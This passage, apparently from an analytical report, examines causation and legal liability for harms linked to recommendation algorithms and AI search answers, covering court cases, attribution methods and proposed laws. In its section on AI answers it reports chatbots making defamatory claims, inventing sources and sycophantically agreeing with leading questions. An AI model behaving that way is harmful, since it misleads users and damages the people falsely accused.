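The best reply to the argument from rarity is that a type of harm can be foreseeable even when the particular attacker is not. A carmaker whose brakes fail once in a million journeys can't say which driver will crash, but it knows that someone will. Likewise, the platform in the table can be nearly certain of at least one attack in ten years. *Derdiarian* supports this approach because the contractor needed to foresee only a car entering the site. Rivera's argument about the prevalence of mass shootings also concerns the general danger rather than Gendron in particular.

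The fact that mass shootings are common is not enough to support this reply. The chance of an attack in ten years is already 63% without recommendations, because the platform has so many users. If recommendations raised the risk by only 10%, the chance would be 67%, and the minimum probability of causation would be about 9%. A company can therefore foresee that one of its users will kill people and still have no reason to think its product will be the cause. To be on notice of that danger, it would need evidence that recommendations raise the risk, perhaps from its own research on how they affect users who show an interest in violence. A jury might have heard such evidence if the case had gone ahead.

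Halligan's worry about broad liability applies here too. News coverage of shootings may inspire further shootings, and a large broadcaster could make a similar calculation about its viewers. A court that accepts the class-of-harm argument therefore also needs a test for whether the company acted unreasonably. The likely cost of safer recommendations and the number of attacks they might prevent would both be relevant to that test.

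### Terrorism and ethnic violence

Victims of other attacks have tried different causal theories.

| Claim | How the platform allegedly contributed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Twitter v. Taamneh* | Hosting and recommending Islamic State content helped the group that carried out a 2017 nightclub attack in Istanbul | The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2023 |
| *Gonzalez v. Google* | YouTube recommended videos that helped Islamic State recruit before the 2015 Paris attacks | The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2023 without ruling on Section 230 |
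| *M.P. v. Meta* | Facebook directed white supremacist propaganda to the man who murdered nine Black people in a Charleston church in 2015 | The Fourth Circuit applied Section 230, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025 |
| Rohingya refugees' claim | Facebook amplified hatred that contributed to the 2017 killings in Myanmar | A federal judge in California dismissed the claim as too late |
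| Abrham Meareg's claim | Facebook amplified posts attacking his father, whom gunmen killed in Ethiopia in 2021 | Kenya's High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case |

The *Taamneh* and *Gonzalez* plaintiffs relied on the US Anti-Terrorism Act, which covers injuries "by reason of an act of international terrorism", according to the earlier appeals ruling reproduced by FindLaw. They linked the platforms to the attacks through Islamic State as an organisation, rather than through what one user saw in a feed. The *Taamneh* plaintiffs didn't allege that the Istanbul gunman had used the platforms. The main question was whether the companies had knowingly given substantial help to the attack. The Supreme Court thought they hadn't, since their algorithms treated Islamic State's videos like any others. The decision is about culpable assistance and doesn't establish that recommendations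 had no effect on recruitment.

*M.P.* is much closer to the Buffalo case, because the plaintiff alleged that the killer himself had absorbed propaganda that Facebook selected for him. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, compared Facebook's ranking to a newspaper editor's choice of front-page stories. That comparison helps explain why Facebook counts as a publisher, but it gives no reason to doubt causation, since putting a story on the front page also gets more people to read it.

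The Rohingya refugees argued that years of amplified hatred across a whole society made mass violence against them more likely. On this theory, they wouldn't need to prove what any one soldier had read. An expert could in principle try to estimate how many fewer attacks there would have been with a different ranking system. But the Myanmar military planned its own campaign and also spread propaganda on Facebook, and it might have acted even without algorithmic amplification. The judge dismissed the claim because it was filed too late, so no court tested the causal theory.

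The Ethiopian claim has the shortest causal chain. Facebook posts named Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and encouraged hostility towards him during a civil war. His son says he reported the posts before gunmen killed his father. If so, the company had a warning about a particular man, and the base rate for ordinary users no longer describes his risk. The Kenyan court ruled only that it had jurisdiction. To apportion responsibility between the posts and the ranking, it would need to know whether the gunmen found the professor through recommended posts, posts sent by friends, or neighbours who already knew where he lived.

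## Dividing responsibility between an AI answer and its sources

In the lawsuits over feeds, people wrote the harmful posts and software affected who saw them. Chatbots and search summaries also change the wording. Google's AI Overview, for example, may show a written answer above the usual links. Software first retrieves passages from web pages that seem relevant, then a language model writes the answer using the question, those passages and what it learned in training.

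A false statement in an AI answer can come from the author of a source page, from the model, or from both. The answer can also reach many people who would never have opened the page. To estimate the operator's share of responsibility, an investigator needs to know where the false statement came from and how many people saw it only because of the answer.

### Tracing each claim

The investigator should first save the question, the answer, its links and the date, because the same search may produce a different answer later. She then splits the answer into separate claims and looks for each one in the linked pages. If a claim isn't there, she checks pages that the system retrieved but didn't link to, which usually requires the operator's records. Finally, she searches the wider web, since the model may have learned the claim in training.

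Before suing Google in March 2025, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, checked the claims in an AI Overview against the four pages it linked to. Employees had found the overview in September 2024, and the company's complaint, *Summons* (2025), quotes it. According to the overview, the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River over deceptive sales practices. The linked pages were a newspaper article about hidden fees for solar panels, a customer's review, the attorney general's announcement of a lawsuit against other solar businesses, and a local news report on that lawsuit. Wolf River alleges that none of the pages reports a lawsuit against it, and that the announcement and the local report never mention the company.

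The most likely explanation is that the model combined a true report about other companies with pages about Wolf River. But the company describes checking only the linked pages, so some other page may have contained the accusation.

The table sorts an invented sample of 100 harmful answers about fasting by type of error.

| Type of error | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful repetition of a false source | A blogger wrote that fasting cures diabetes, and the answer repeats it | 34 |
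| Distortion of a true source | A woman described a single ten-day fast, and the answer recommends one every month | 22 |
| Loss of context | She mentioned that a doctor monitored her, and the answer leaves this out | 18 |
| Wrong combination of sources | One page describes a ten-day fast, another describes a safe ten-hour fast, and the answer calls the ten-day fast safe | 16 |
| Invention | No page contains the claim | 10 |

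Loss of context also covers answers that present satire as fact, old news as current, or a scientist's tentative suggestion as a finding. If an answer contains several errors, the investigator should classify the one that did the harm. Two people should sort the answers independently, because distortion and loss of context are often hard to tell apart. If 10 of 100 sampled answers are inventions, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

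In 34 of these answers the falsehood came from the source alone, and in 10 from the model alone. The other 56 needed both, because the source supplied the material and the model changed its meaning. Removing the sources would have eliminated the false claim from 90 answers, and a model that reported its sources accurately would have eliminated it from 66. These excess shares add up to 156% because both include the 56 answers that needed both causes. Shapley shares would split those 56 equally, assigning 62 answers to the sources and 38 to the model.

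But 28 of the sources' 62 comes from counting half of the 56 answers, and nobody who wrote the sources for those answers made a false claim. The woman who mentioned her doctor is a but-for cause of the answer that left the doctor out, yet it would be strange to blame her for it. If responsibility for the falsehoods is assigned by fault, the authors' share drops to 34 and the operator's rises to 66.

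### Adding reach and belief

Suppose 1,000 people read one of these answers, and 150 of them would otherwise have opened the page it came from. If the answer repeats a false claim from the page, those 150 would have seen the claim anyway, so the answer added 850 exposures. If the page was accurate and the answer distorted it into a false claim, the answer added all 1,000 exposures, and up to 150 people miss the accurate version they would have read.

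If all 100 answers had this many readers, people would see the false claims 100,000 times. With an ordinary list of search results instead, they would have seen them 5,100 times, which is 150 readers for each of the 34 false sources. The operator's excess share of exposure is therefore about 95%, even though a third of the falsehoods came from the sources alone. The share would be lower if some readers would have found the same claim on another page.

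A false claim may do little harm if nobody believes it, and a paraphrase may be more or less convincing than the original. To measure the difference, researchers could randomly assign people to read an AI answer, the original page or neither, then ask what they believe. Suppose 10% of people who read neither think a ten-day fast is safe without a doctor, compared with 14% of those who read the woman's post and 30% of those who read the AI answer that leaves out her doctor.

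With the answer, 300 of the 1,000 readers hold the false belief. Without the answer, 150 would have read the post and 850 would have read nothing on the subject, so 106 would have held the belief. The answer therefore added 194 readers who hold it.

| What the answer did | Calculation | False beliefs added |
|---|---|---|
| Left out the doctor for people who would have read the post | 150 × 16% | 24 |
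| Brought the post's own message to new readers | 850 × 4% | 34 |
| Left out the doctor for those new readers | 850 × 16% | 136 |

If Google had shown the original post to all 1,000 people, it would have added only 34 false beliefs. Most of the effect depends on both the rewording and the extra readers. The post is still a cause of nearly all of the effect, because without it the model would have had nothing to summarise.

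### Testing which passages shaped an answer

By reading the pages, an investigator can find where a claim might have come from. If she can also run the model, she can test which passages the claim depended on. The simplest test is to remove one source and generate the answer again:

$$\text{effect of a source} = \text{chance of the claim with every source} - \text{chance without that one}$$

With 20 passages, this takes 21 sets of runs. Each set needs several runs because the model's answers vary.

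This test fails when sources are redundant. Suppose two blogs recommend the ten-day fast. The chance that the answer recommends it is 90% with both blogs, 88% with only one and 5% with neither. Removing one blog lowers the chance by only 2 points, so each appears almost irrelevant, although removing both lowers it by 85. Courts have the same problem when two fires merge and either alone would have caused the damage.

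*ContextCite* (2024) uses the probability that the model would produce the original answer from a given set of passages. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the words and word fragments that the model generates one at a time. The product is tiny even for a likely answer (100 tokens with a probability of 90% each give about 0.003%), so researchers compare such probabilities on a logarithmic scale. The method removes random sets of passages, records how the probability changes and fits a regression:

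$$\text{predicted score} = b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots$$

Here $v_1$ is 1 if the first passage is present and 0 if it is absent, $w_1$ is that passage's estimated contribution, and $b$ is the score with no passages. The method can score a single statement as well as a whole answer, so it is useful for tracing claims. It requires testing dozens or hundreds of removals rather than every possible combination. An investigator can check its accuracy by comparing the regression's predictions with the actual scores for combinations left out of the fitting.

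Redundant sources also make the regression inaccurate, because it adds their contributions together. If she fits it directly to the four percentages for the two blogs, each blog gets a weight of 42.5 percentage points, and the predicted chance is 110% with both blogs and 25% with neither. The true figures are 90% and 5%. A logarithmic scale can prevent impossible predictions like 110%, but the blogs' contributions still won't add up.

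An investigator can instead calculate Shapley values, treating each document as a cause. Each blog again gets 42.5 points, half of the full effect. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since 20 documents have more than a million combinations. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for a few documents. The paper also assumes that documents are independent, which it calls unrealistic because pages retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

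*MaxShapley* (2025) and *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) use this approach to credit the sources of AI-written answers fairly. But copying can distort the shares. If one of the two bloggers publishes the same post on a second site, that blogger has two of three interchangeable documents, and their combined share rises from half to two-thirds. An investigator should therefore group copies by author before dividing responsibility.

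If the model learned the claim in training, there is no passage to remove. The direct test would be to retrain the model without a suspect document, which is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions estimate what retraining would show. They calculate how much removing the document would shift each of the model's internal settings, multiply each shift by how strongly that setting affects the chance that the model makes the claim, and add up the products. With billions of settings, the calculation needs rough approximations. The method also works best for small changes, so it can go badly wrong when thousands of training documents contain the same claim. It requires both the model and its training data, which outsiders rarely have.

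All of these methods divide influence among documents and assign none to the operator. The two blogs account for 85 percentage points of the chance that this model recommends the fast, but a more cautious model might have ignored them both. To estimate the operator's contribution, the investigator also has to vary the system, for example by giving the same passages to an earlier version of the model or to software that only quotes them.

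A passage's influence on the wording also does not show that its author caused the harm. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), considered AI Overviews that accused a publisher of running scams. One accusation was that it billed people for services such as "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never took place. The court found that this accusation evidently came from a law firm's warning about a different company. The warning would tend to score high on all of these tests, because removing it would probably have removed the accusation, even though the law firm had written nothing about the publisher.

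### How often answers misrepresent their sources

In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, measured such errors in AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that the study used the free versions and that 81% of 2,709 answers had some kind of issue.

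| Issue | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major factual error | 20% |

Some answers must have had both sourcing and factual problems, since those two figures add up to more than 45%. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that some answers presented opinion or satire as fact. Averages across products can also mislead. The EBU and BBC found a significant sourcing problem in 72% of Gemini's answers but in fewer than 25% of the answers from each of the other assistants. Anyone using such a rate in a dispute needs the figure for the product and date involved, especially because companies have updated their models since 2025.

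The study doesn't estimate harm. A sourcing problem could be anything from a missing link under an accurate answer, which may harm nobody, to a false claim attributed to a broadcaster, which can harm both the broadcaster and the reader. The journalists worked for organisations with a stake in how assistants treat news, so they may have judged more strictly than other readers would. The study also didn't measure what people would have read or believed without the assistants.

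*German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study that found regular errors in Google's search summaries, as well as facts that the cited sources didn't support. An answer can be true even though its links don't support it, or false because it accurately reports a false page, so the rate of unsupported claims can't be treated as the rate of false ones.

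The user's question can also be a cause. The EBU and BBC list sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think, among assistants' faults. The Munich searches combined the publisher's name with the German word for a fraud scheme, and both of the disputed answers began with "Yes". A neutral question might not have produced the accusations. But the users may not have thought of the word themselves, because Google's autocomplete suggested it after the publisher's name.

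Wolf River makes a similar allegation about the autocomplete suggestion "Wolf River Electric lawsuit". It quotes Google's explanation that autocomplete reflects real searches. People who saw the false claim and looked it up may therefore have led Google to suggest the same search to others, much as clicks on a post can bring it more viewers.

### Does paraphrasing make the operator an author?

In the United States, how responsibility is divided affects whether Section 230 applies. The legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it doesn't protect AI-generated content. Their position is strongest when the model invents a claim, because the claim has no other author. It is also strong when the model combines information wrongly, because a model that turns a lawful news report into a libel has materially contributed to what makes the statement unlawful. It seems weakest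 when the model repeats a source faithfully, because the operator can argue that somebody else provided the information and the model only changed the wording.

The Munich court applied German law, so it didn't have to consider Section 230. It held that the overviews were Google's own statements and that Google was directly responsible for them. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers this theory of liability more unusual than the falsehood itself. The court pointed out that the overviews had their own wording and structure, including advice to readers, and that only Google could influence the system. Above all, none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious companies named in the overviews.

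The court also considered a counterfactual baseline in which Google showed only ordinary search results. It thought the law firm's warning would probably not have appeared, and certainly not as the first source, because the warning had nothing to do with the publisher. The court inferred this from the article's content and did not run a test.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the overview was complete in itself and gave readers no reason to check it. The court also worried that if Google weren't responsible, the publisher might have no remedy, because it couldn't sue the people who wrote the linked pages over a statement they had never made.

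Some of the accusations may have been based on real customer reviews, such as the claim that the publisher kept demanding money from people who had already paid. The court held Google responsible for these too. It reasoned that Google had adopted the claims by stating them in wording the reviews didn't use, and that Google hadn't shown they were true.

Assigning responsibility to the operator is harder to justify in terms of causation if the only ground is that the overview reworded its sources. An operator could then avoid responsibility by quoting a false review word for word, even though the quotation would mislead many of the same people. A better argument is that the overview lost context by turning individual customers' complaints into statements about how the company behaves. A quotation that named the reviewer would have kept that context.

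The publisher and its subsidiary lost on two statements. They hadn't shown that one, about working with a debt collector, was false. The other, about selling subscriptions dishonestly, wasn't in the overviews and was at most a conclusion readers might draw. The court granted an injunction against the remaining statements, which German law allows without proof of fault. Because it awarded no damages, the court didn't need to estimate how much harm the overviews had done or how much of that harm was due to the sources. The ruling isn't final, and Connor, a journalist at the German broadcaster DW, reports that Google said it would appeal.

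PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected surgeons' complaint about an AI Overview because the text wasn't false when read in full. The court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview. The question of authorship also arises outside defamation. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor brought trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-generated text about imitation scents.

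### Proving that the answer did damage

Plaintiffs seeking damages usually need evidence that the answer reached people and affected them. Wolf River's evidence is unusually direct. According to PPC Land, former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after Google searches led them to believe it had settled a lawsuit with the attorney general. *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the company claimed more than $24 million in damages.

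Statements like these connect particular losses to the false claim, which is better evidence than a fall in sales after the overview appeared. The company would still need to show what those customers would have done after seeing ordinary search results, including any genuine complaints. If 20 customers cancelled and 5 would have done so anyway after reading the reviews, the false claim about a lawsuit accounts for 15 cancellations. No court has tested this evidence at trial. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a state court because Google missed a deadline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

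Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued Meta and Google over their chatbots. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. He is seeking $15 million from Google. As of autumn 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025 that Starbuck considers defamatory, including false accusations of sexual assault and a false criminal record. He alleges that Google's AI also made up its sources. If so, there are no human authors to share responsibility, and the main causal questions are who saw the outputs and what effect they had.

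Starbuck's largest figure for exposure came from the AI's own output, which put the number of users who had received false information about him at 2,843,917. Google objected that he was treating its AI as unreliable about his life but reliable about its audience. The judge accepted the figure for the time being, because at this stage a claim only has to be possible. It is a very weak estimate unless Google's records confirm it. Those records could also show whether anyone besides Starbuck received each output. An accusation that only he saw couldn't have damaged his reputation, although it might have distressed him.

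He also says that two people approached him about claims they had seen, and that one of them seemed to believe he had taken part in the 2021 Capitol riot. In July 2026 the judge allowed the case to continue. The decision does not settle who the author of an AI output is, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory.

Google also pointed to its warnings that its AI can be wrong, citing *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that OpenAI won in May 2025. After examining the evidence, the Georgia court concluded that a reasonable reader in the recipient's position wouldn't have believed ChatGPT's false statement. The Delaware judge thought it was too early to decide the same question in Starbuck's case, because the court had no evidence of which warnings users saw.

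Google has used the same defence in Illinois against a man who says an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence for multiple murders. According to *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (Mealey's, 2025), Google argued in January 2026 that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking the overviews as fact. The Munich court, by contrast, observed that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

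Researchers could test both views by adding a fourth group to the fasting experiment. This group would read the same AI answer with the warning displayed as users normally see it. If the warning lowered the share of people with the false belief from 30% to 25%, it would prevent 50 of the 300 false beliefs, but the answer would still have added 144.

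## Judging causal claims in policy debates

Policy debates often compress the evidence on amplification into one number, such as the share of viewing that an algorithm "drives". Five questions are a good first test of such a claim:

1. What is the baseline?
2. What outcome does the number measure?
3. What design produced it: a count, a survey, a comparison or an experiment?
4. Which people does it describe, on which version of the service?
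5. Which part of the chain from ranking to injury does it cover?

The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues answers all five questions. It randomly assigned American users in 2023 to the algorithmic or chronological feed, and it covers the step from feed to attitudes. Two much better-known figures do less well on them.

### Where the 70% and the 64% came from

The claim that about 70% of YouTube viewing comes from recommendations dates to January 2018, when Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, spoke at CES, an electronics trade show. The exact number is uncertain. CBS News' *CES* reports that Mohan attributed "more than 75 percent" of viewing time to recommendations, while VideoNuze's *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch*, an almost identical report, gives "more than 70 percent". Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own*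 (2018) also gives 70% of watch time and contrasts recommendations with searches.

Cheddar's *YouTube Ventures Into the Golden Age of TV* soon changed the outcome too, reporting the figure as 70% of views rather than 70% of viewing time. If someone watches one recommended 40-minute film and four two-minute clips she searched for, recommendations account for 83% of her viewing time but 20% of her views.

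The other figure comes from a 2016 internal Facebook presentation, which Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) made public in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. The presentation's author, Facebook sociologist Monica Lee, had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. The presentation stated that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mostly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

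In a news summary that the Social Science Research Council reposted, this figure became 64% of the people who joined, who "only did so" because of the recommendation. The share of joins can differ a lot from the share of people. If one enthusiast joins 16 groups through recommendations and nine other people each join one group at a friend's invitation, the tools account for 64% of joins but only 10% of people.

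| | YouTube, 70% | Facebook, 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None given | None given |
| Outcome | Time spent watching | Joins to extremist groups |
| Design | Probably a count of referrals | Probably a count of referrals |
| Population | All viewing, around the start of 2018 | Facebook in 2016, perhaps only German political groups |
| Part of the chain | Ranking to viewing | Recommendation to membership |

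In the presentation, "due to" may describe where the activity came from rather than what caused it, because the text goes on to identify the tools that most of the activity came from, which could be found in a log of clicks. A figure for all of YouTube also may not fit the videos that worry legislators. In the browsing panel described earlier, people reached only 44% of far-right videos from another YouTube video or the homepage.

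### Why a referral isn't an effect

A referral count attributes each view or join to the last link the user followed, even if the user would have viewed or joined anyway. Suppose 64 of 100 joins to extremist groups come through recommendation tools. The effect of the tools depends on what those users and their friends would have done without the recommendations.

| Without the recommendation tools | Joins prevented |
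|---|---|
| 40 of the 64 would have happened anyway, through searches or friends | 24 |
| None of the 64 would have happened | 64 |
| None of the 64 would have happened, nor would 16 others that followed invitations from people who joined through the tools | 80 |

So the true excess share could be well below 64% or above it. Facebook could have estimated it by hiding the tools from randomly chosen users and comparing how many extremist groups they and other users joined. To capture the invitations too, it would have had to hide the tools from whole groups of friends.

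The main complication on YouTube is that people can fill their time without recommendations. If a user watches for 60 minutes, 42 of them through recommendations, and would have watched for 50 minutes without any, recommendations supplied 70% of her viewing but caused only 17% of it. Mohan did make a causal claim at CES, though people repeat it less often. He said that mobile sessions averaged more than 60 minutes "because of what our recommendations engines are putting in front of you". That claim implies a baseline, and YouTube could test it.

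Neither figure shows that anyone was injured. The 64% figure is better evidence of what Facebook knew than of what its tools caused. A company that sees its own software leading people to extremist groups has reason to investigate, even if those people would have joined anyway.

### What the American bills would require someone to prove

Legislators have to decide who must prove what before a platform pays or changes its design. The table's entries for the two children's bills draw on the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

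| Measure | Status | What someone must show |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Accountability Act (US) | Introduced in November 2025 | Careless design of an algorithm led to a foreseeable bodily injury |
| Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA (US Senate) | Committee approval in August 2026 | A company took too little care over a feature that foreseeably contributes to a listed harm |
| KIDS Act (US House) | Passed the House in June 2026 | A company lacks reasonable policies or required safeguards |
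| In Real Life Act (US) | Unveiled in September 2026 | A large platform promotes content using personal data |
| New York and California feed laws | Enacted in 2024 | A minor got a personalised feed without a parent's consent |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | In force | A company assessed or reduced its risks inadequately |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | In force, with children's duties since July 2025 | A company assessed or reduced its risks inadequately |

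The *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025), a US Senate bill, would require the most direct proof of causation. Platforms with at least a million registered users would have to take reasonable care that their recommendation algorithms don't cause foreseeable injury or death. The injury need only be attributable "in whole or in part" to the algorithm. A platform that broke this duty would lose its main Section 230 protection, and victims could sue for damages. *Utah Rep. Mike Kennedy introduces the Algorithm Accountability Act to protect families* (2025), from Kennedy's office, announced a companion bill in the House. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *Algorithm Accountability Act*, lists the Senate version as introduced.

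"In part" means that the platform can't avoid liability by blaming the posts. But a victim could sue only over an injury caused by the platform's carelessness, so the baseline is a carefully designed algorithm rather than a chronological feed. Suppose 220 of the imaginary service's users would have been harmed under careful ranking, instead of 300. A chronological feed would have prevented 150 injuries, but the platform's carelessness caused only 80.

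The bill exempts chronological feeds and the first results of a user's search. Someone who searched for fasting posts and then kept scrolling into recommendations would be covered again. The bill doesn't define bodily injury, so a court would have to decide whether depression or an eating disorder counts.

The *Algorithm Accountability Act One Pager* (2025), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, compares platforms to manufacturers, who are accountable when a product's design foreseeably causes harm. According to FIRE, a free-speech group, Kelly and his co-sponsor John Curtis previewed the bill at an event about political violence, which they think algorithms fuel. The bill covers injuries that a user inflicts on others, which would help victims like those in Buffalo overcome Section 230. But they would still have to show that the attack was foreseeable and that the algorithm helped cause it,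 and the evidence for this is much thinner than the evidence on teenagers' mood.

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (KOSA, 2025) required platforms to take care over any design feature that "a reasonable and prudent person" would agree contributes to a foreseeable harm to people under 17. The harms included eating disorders, compulsive use, and depression and anxiety related to compulsive use. The test sets no minimum for how much a feature must contribute, so autoplay could qualify if it made fasting videos more harmful, even if it had almost no effect on the harm from cooking videos.

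The House left this duty out of its version, which passed by 267 votes to 117 according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). The House bill instead requires reasonable policies against threats of violence, sexual exploitation, sales of drugs and similar products, and financial deception. That list omits eating disorders and depression, the harms for which the causal role of design is hardest to prove. The bill does address compulsive use, but through required safeguards, including a way for minors to turn off personalised recommendations.

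In Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), the Senate bill's sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, argues that without a duty of care, companies will keep putting profit before children's safety. Her bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*), but the two chambers still had to work out their differences (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

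A tax on platforms would not require anyone to prove that a particular recommendation caused harm. MediaPost's *Bill Would Tax Platforms That Make Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) describes Senator Chris Murphy's proposal to tax platforms with at least $500 million in advertising revenue at rates from 10% to 50% if they use personal data to promote content. But justifying the rate would still require an estimate of the total harm that personalisation adds, and a tax on revenue gives a platform no reason to make its personalised feed safer.

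### State feed laws and the First Amendment

Laws in New York and California require a parent's consent before a minor can be shown an "addictive feed", meaning one that uses the minor's data to choose what to show. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules, which she proposed in September 2025. That month, the Ninth Circuit refused to block most of California's law but blocked a rule about displaying "like" counts.

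To enforce these laws, a state only has to show what kind of feed a child received. Causation becomes an issue when the law is challenged as unconstitutional, and the amount of proof required depends on how judges classify the law. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors. Because the law targeted content, the state needed to show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors, and studies that showed mainly correlations weren't enough. If a law doesn't depend on content, judges give legislators more room to act on reasonable predictions. A state therefore has a strong reason to describe its law as regulating the feed rather than the posts, just as K.G.M.'s lawyers had a reason to blame design.

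### Europe's duty to assess risk

The EU's Digital Services Act makes companies do more of the work. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to children and public health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission thinks TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also thinks TikTok's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss. The Commission relied on TikTok's own reports and data, published research and interviews with experts.

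This evidence could show that the risk assessment was poor without showing that infinite scroll made anyone ill. Some of the public evidence would fail the five questions if used as proof of harm. For example, a Commission spokesman quoted by TRT World said that TikTok is the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds. That compares TikTok with other apps rather than with a version of TikTok without infinite scroll, but it's still a good reason to require TikTok to investigate.

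TikTok rejects the findings, as the title of Daher (2026), *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings*, indicates. In July, the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine as EU finds Instagram breach* notes that a preliminary finding carries no penalty and that Meta can defend itself before any final decision. A fine could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

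EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the TikTok finding as the kind of case the law was made for. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable. It reports that the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". It is easy to check whether the default settings have changed, but judging the change to the recommender requires a baseline, since a company might claim to have complied by slightly lowering the weight on comments.

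Britain's Online Safety Act also requires services to assess and reduce risks. For children, the duties cover some listed types of content, such as material that promotes suicide or eating disorders, and other content that presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children". That standard concerns risk across a population, so the regulator, Ofcom, needn't trace one child's injury to one recommendation. Under Ofcom's codes, services with risky recommender systems should keep the most harmful listed content out of children's feeds. Unlike the American design claims, this approach openly regulates ranking according to what the posts contain.

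### How much proof to demand

People who would act on plausible risk argue that waiting also has a cost. If a rule costs $C$ and would prevent harm worth $H$ if critics of the platforms are right, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the probability that they are right is above

$$\frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose turning off infinite scroll by default would cost $50 million a year in lost convenience and revenue, and might prevent harm worth $200 million. The rule is worth adopting if the chance that it would prevent the harm is above 25%. Someone who puts that chance at 40% should support the rule, even though 40% wouldn't satisfy a civil court.

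People who would act only on demonstrated effects can reply that plausible remedies often fall short. Meta's chronological feed, for instance, showed Facebook users a larger share of untrustworthy content without measurably reducing polarisation. A remedy can therefore do harm, which should be counted in $C$. But a strict demand for proof rewards companies for not investigating, and it is hard to meet when ethics boards won't allow the most informative trials and the companies hold the data.

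A third group would regulate design without regard to content. In a document about KOSA, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, responds to worries about censorship by saying that the bill restricts harmful design features, not what users post. This is convincing for autoplay but less so for recommendations, which the introduced bill also counted as a design feature. A platform can hardly stop its recommender from contributing to eating disorders without considering which posts it recommends.

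Finally, some people oppose regulating curation. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) states one version of this position in its title. Zach Lilly of the industry group NetChoice told Roll Call that any law treating legal speech as inherently harmful fails the First Amendment's test. This argument could hold even if ranking causes harm, so it isn't evidence that ranking has no effect, although companies sometimes make both points together.

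How strong the evidence must be should probably depend on the remedy. Moderate evidence seems enough to change a default that users can change back, especially if regulators measure the effects. Damages for one person's injury, or rules that make lawful posts harder to find, need stronger evidence because mistakes are harder to undo.

### Would liability suppress lawful speech?

According to Roll Call, critics say a duty of care would lead platforms to remove large amounts of protected speech. The *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026), from Senator Edward Markey's office, raises the narrower concern that officials could use the law against LGBTQ+ young people.

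Suppose a service hosts 1,000 posts about eating disorders, of which 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless or helpful. Each post earns $2, and each dangerous one costs an average of $500 in legal claims. If the service can't tell them apart, it will stop recommending all of them, because they bring in $2,000 and cost $25,000. It has this incentive because it pays for the harm, while readers lose the benefit of the 950 other posts.

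Software that catches 80% of the dangerous posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others would leave 10 dangerous posts and 855 others. The remaining posts would earn $1,730 but cost $5,000 in claims, so the service would still drop the subject. The errors in the TikTok audit by Jamie and colleagues suggest that real classifiers may do no better.

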